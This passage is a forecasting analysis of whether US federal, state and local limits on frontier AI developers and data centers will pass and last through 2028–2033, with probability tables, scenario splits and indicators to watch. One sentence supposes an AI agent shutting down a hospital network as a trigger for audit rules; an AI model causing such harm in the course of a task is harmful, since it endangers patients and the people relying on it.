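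The federal column covers whether, by the end of 2028, Congress will place a binding duty on frontier developers that officials still enforce at the end of 2033. The state column uses the same dates for a state law stricter than today's, meaning one that requires outside audits or lets the state stop a release. For local limits, the question is whether at least 11 of the 22 that voters approved in November will be in force at the end of 2031.

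| Link | Local limits | Stricter state law | Federal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: Pew's "more concerned" share stays above 45% through 2028 | Not needed | 90% (85–95) | 90% (85–95) |
| Salience: a fifth of Americans keep AI in their top five priorities for most of 2027 and 2028 | Not needed | 65% (50–80) | 65% (50–80) |
| Enactment, given both | Done | 65% (45–80) | 40% (25–55) |
| Survival, given enactment | 86% (75–93) | 50% (35–65) | 65% (50–80) |
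| All four links | 86% | 19% | 15% |
| Added by other routes | – | 7% | 4% |
| Total | **86%** | **26%** | **19%** |

The "other routes" row covers laws that pass although persistence or salience fails, because executives or security officials want them. Persistence or salience fails in 41.5% of cases (1 − 0.9 × 0.65). The federal duty has an estimated 15% chance of passing in those cases, so its total chance of becoming law by the end of 2028 is 0.585 × 0.40 + 0.415 × 0.15, or about 30%. For the states, the estimated chance in those cases is 35%, and the total is about 53%. Multiplying the low ends of the federal ranges gives 5%, and multiplying the high ends gives 33%. The truth is unlikely to lie at either end, since that would take four errors in the same direction.

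A 30% chance of enactment within two years is higher than the base rate of 20% within six years, because Congress already has bills that would let the government block a model and the largest companies have accepted outside auditors, at least on paper. The forecast is not much higher than 30% because Trump would have to sign, and he has shown much more interest in overriding state laws than in imposing federal duties.

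A federal law's estimated chance of survival is fairly high because a Republican president would have signed it, and a change of party would bring in Democrats, who want it more. A late start date is a larger threat to it than a change of party. State laws are more likely to pass but less likely to last, because they face lawsuits and federal preemption, and legislators may reconsider them, as they did in Colorado.

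If each of the 22 local limits had an independent 60% chance of surviving, at least 11 would survive 88% of the time. At 80% each, at least 11 would almost certainly survive. The larger risk is that a single state law could void many of them at once. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists nine Ohio towns that passed bans. The estimate allows a 15% chance of such a law or an equally sweeping court ruling, after which the count would probably drop below 11.

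Ohio is unlikely to override local bans for now. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and the state has elected a Democratic governor who ran against them and can veto bills until January 2031. Texas has overridden a local ban before, but the winners there campaigned on going further than the towns had. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a halt, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a tax break worth a projected $3.3 billion.

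If Congress passes a federal duty, there is perhaps an even chance that it expressly preempts state safety laws, since that is the obvious concession to win Trump's signature. A law that preempts state laws without imposing a federal duty still has almost no chance of passing.

| By the end of 2028 | State safety laws overridden | State safety laws left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty passes | 15% | 15% |
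| No federal duty | 2% | 68% |

So preemption has about a 17% chance. Over 250 state lawmakers had opposed federal overrides by August, according to an op-ed in Fortune (2026). Democrats found labor, education, privacy, transparency and consumers' right to redress, among other subjects, missing from the White House framework, according to an article on the site of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Each item added to a bill to win Democratic votes gives some Republicans a reason to oppose it.

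### Job losses, accidents, recessions and presidents

The next table splits the same estimates by what happens before mid-2028. It treats the events as mutually exclusive, although a job shock could be part of a recession.

| Event | Chance of the event | Federal duty passes by 2028 | Federal duty still enforced in 2033 | Stricter state law still enforced in 2033 | 11 local limits survive to 2031 |
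|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident traced to an AI model | 20% | 60% | 39% | 38% | 88% |
| Large job losses that most people blame on AI | 10% | 35% | 23% | 28% | 82% |
| Recession that people blame on something else | 20% | 20% | 13% | 20% | 78% |
| None of these | 50% | 20% | 13% | 24% | 89% |
| All cases | 100% | 30% | 19% | 26% | 86% |

**An accident** does the most to turn backlash into law because it makes the public care more about the issue and suggests a specific remedy. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, an audit rule would be an obvious response. Three Mile Island led to new evacuation rules in the same way. Congress also already has AI bills written, which it usually doesn't after an accident.

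Job losses would have more effect on elections than on AI safety law. Workers displaced by imports or robots mostly got tariffs, and displaced office workers would probably get severance rules, a tax on AI companies or a public stake in them. Some of these measures would be binding and might last, but they would not settle whether frontier developers will face lasting safety law.

**A recession** would make AI less salient and towns less willing to give up tax revenue. A crash in AI stocks, however, could start a fight over bailouts that keeps the industry in the news while leaving little time for audits. House Democrats have already drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies, according to Mills and Curi.

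**A change of president** would come too late to affect whether a law passes by 2028, but it would affect whether the law survives. The 65% survival estimate averages 75% if a Democrat wins in 2028 and 55% if a Republican does, since the race is close to even. The chance of a federal duty that is still in force in 2033 is 22% with a Democratic win and 16% with a Republican one. If Congress has passed nothing by January 2029, a Democratic president would make a law more likely than at any time before, though perhaps only until Democratic voters became less concerned.

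### What to watch

Most of these readings will be available by the end of 2027. Each percentage is again this reference's own estimate, revised for the case where that reading comes in and nothing else changes.

| Indicator | Reading that would raise the estimate | Reading that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Share with AI among their top five priorities (Navigator, 21% in October 2026) | 20% or more in spring 2027: federal duty passes, 35% | Under 12%: 22% |
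| Gallup's most important problem, computers and technology (1% or less) | 5% for three months while unemployment is steady: federal duty passes, 40% | None; 1% is what the forecast expects |
| Republican senators who sponsor a bill with a binding duty on developers | Eight or more by the end of 2027: federal duty passes, 50% | Fewer than four: 15% |
| Start date in a federal law, once passed | Within six months of signing: survival, 75% | After January 2029: survival, 50% |
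| Demand for more regulation in the year after a federal law | Demand falls but support for the law's main rule holds: survival, 70% | Both fall by ten points or more: survival, 50% |
| A bill in Ohio to override local data center limits | No such bill gets through either chamber by the end of 2028: local limits, 90% | One passes either chamber: 60% |
| A presidential front-runner who makes AI a central promise | One in each party: a federal law in 2029 or 2030 becomes more likely than not | One party only, with the other campaigning against: more salience, but fewer votes from across the aisle |

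The number of Republican sponsors should get the most weight in a forecast, because no bill can pass without Republican votes and sponsoring a bill is riskier for a senator than answering a poll is for a voter.
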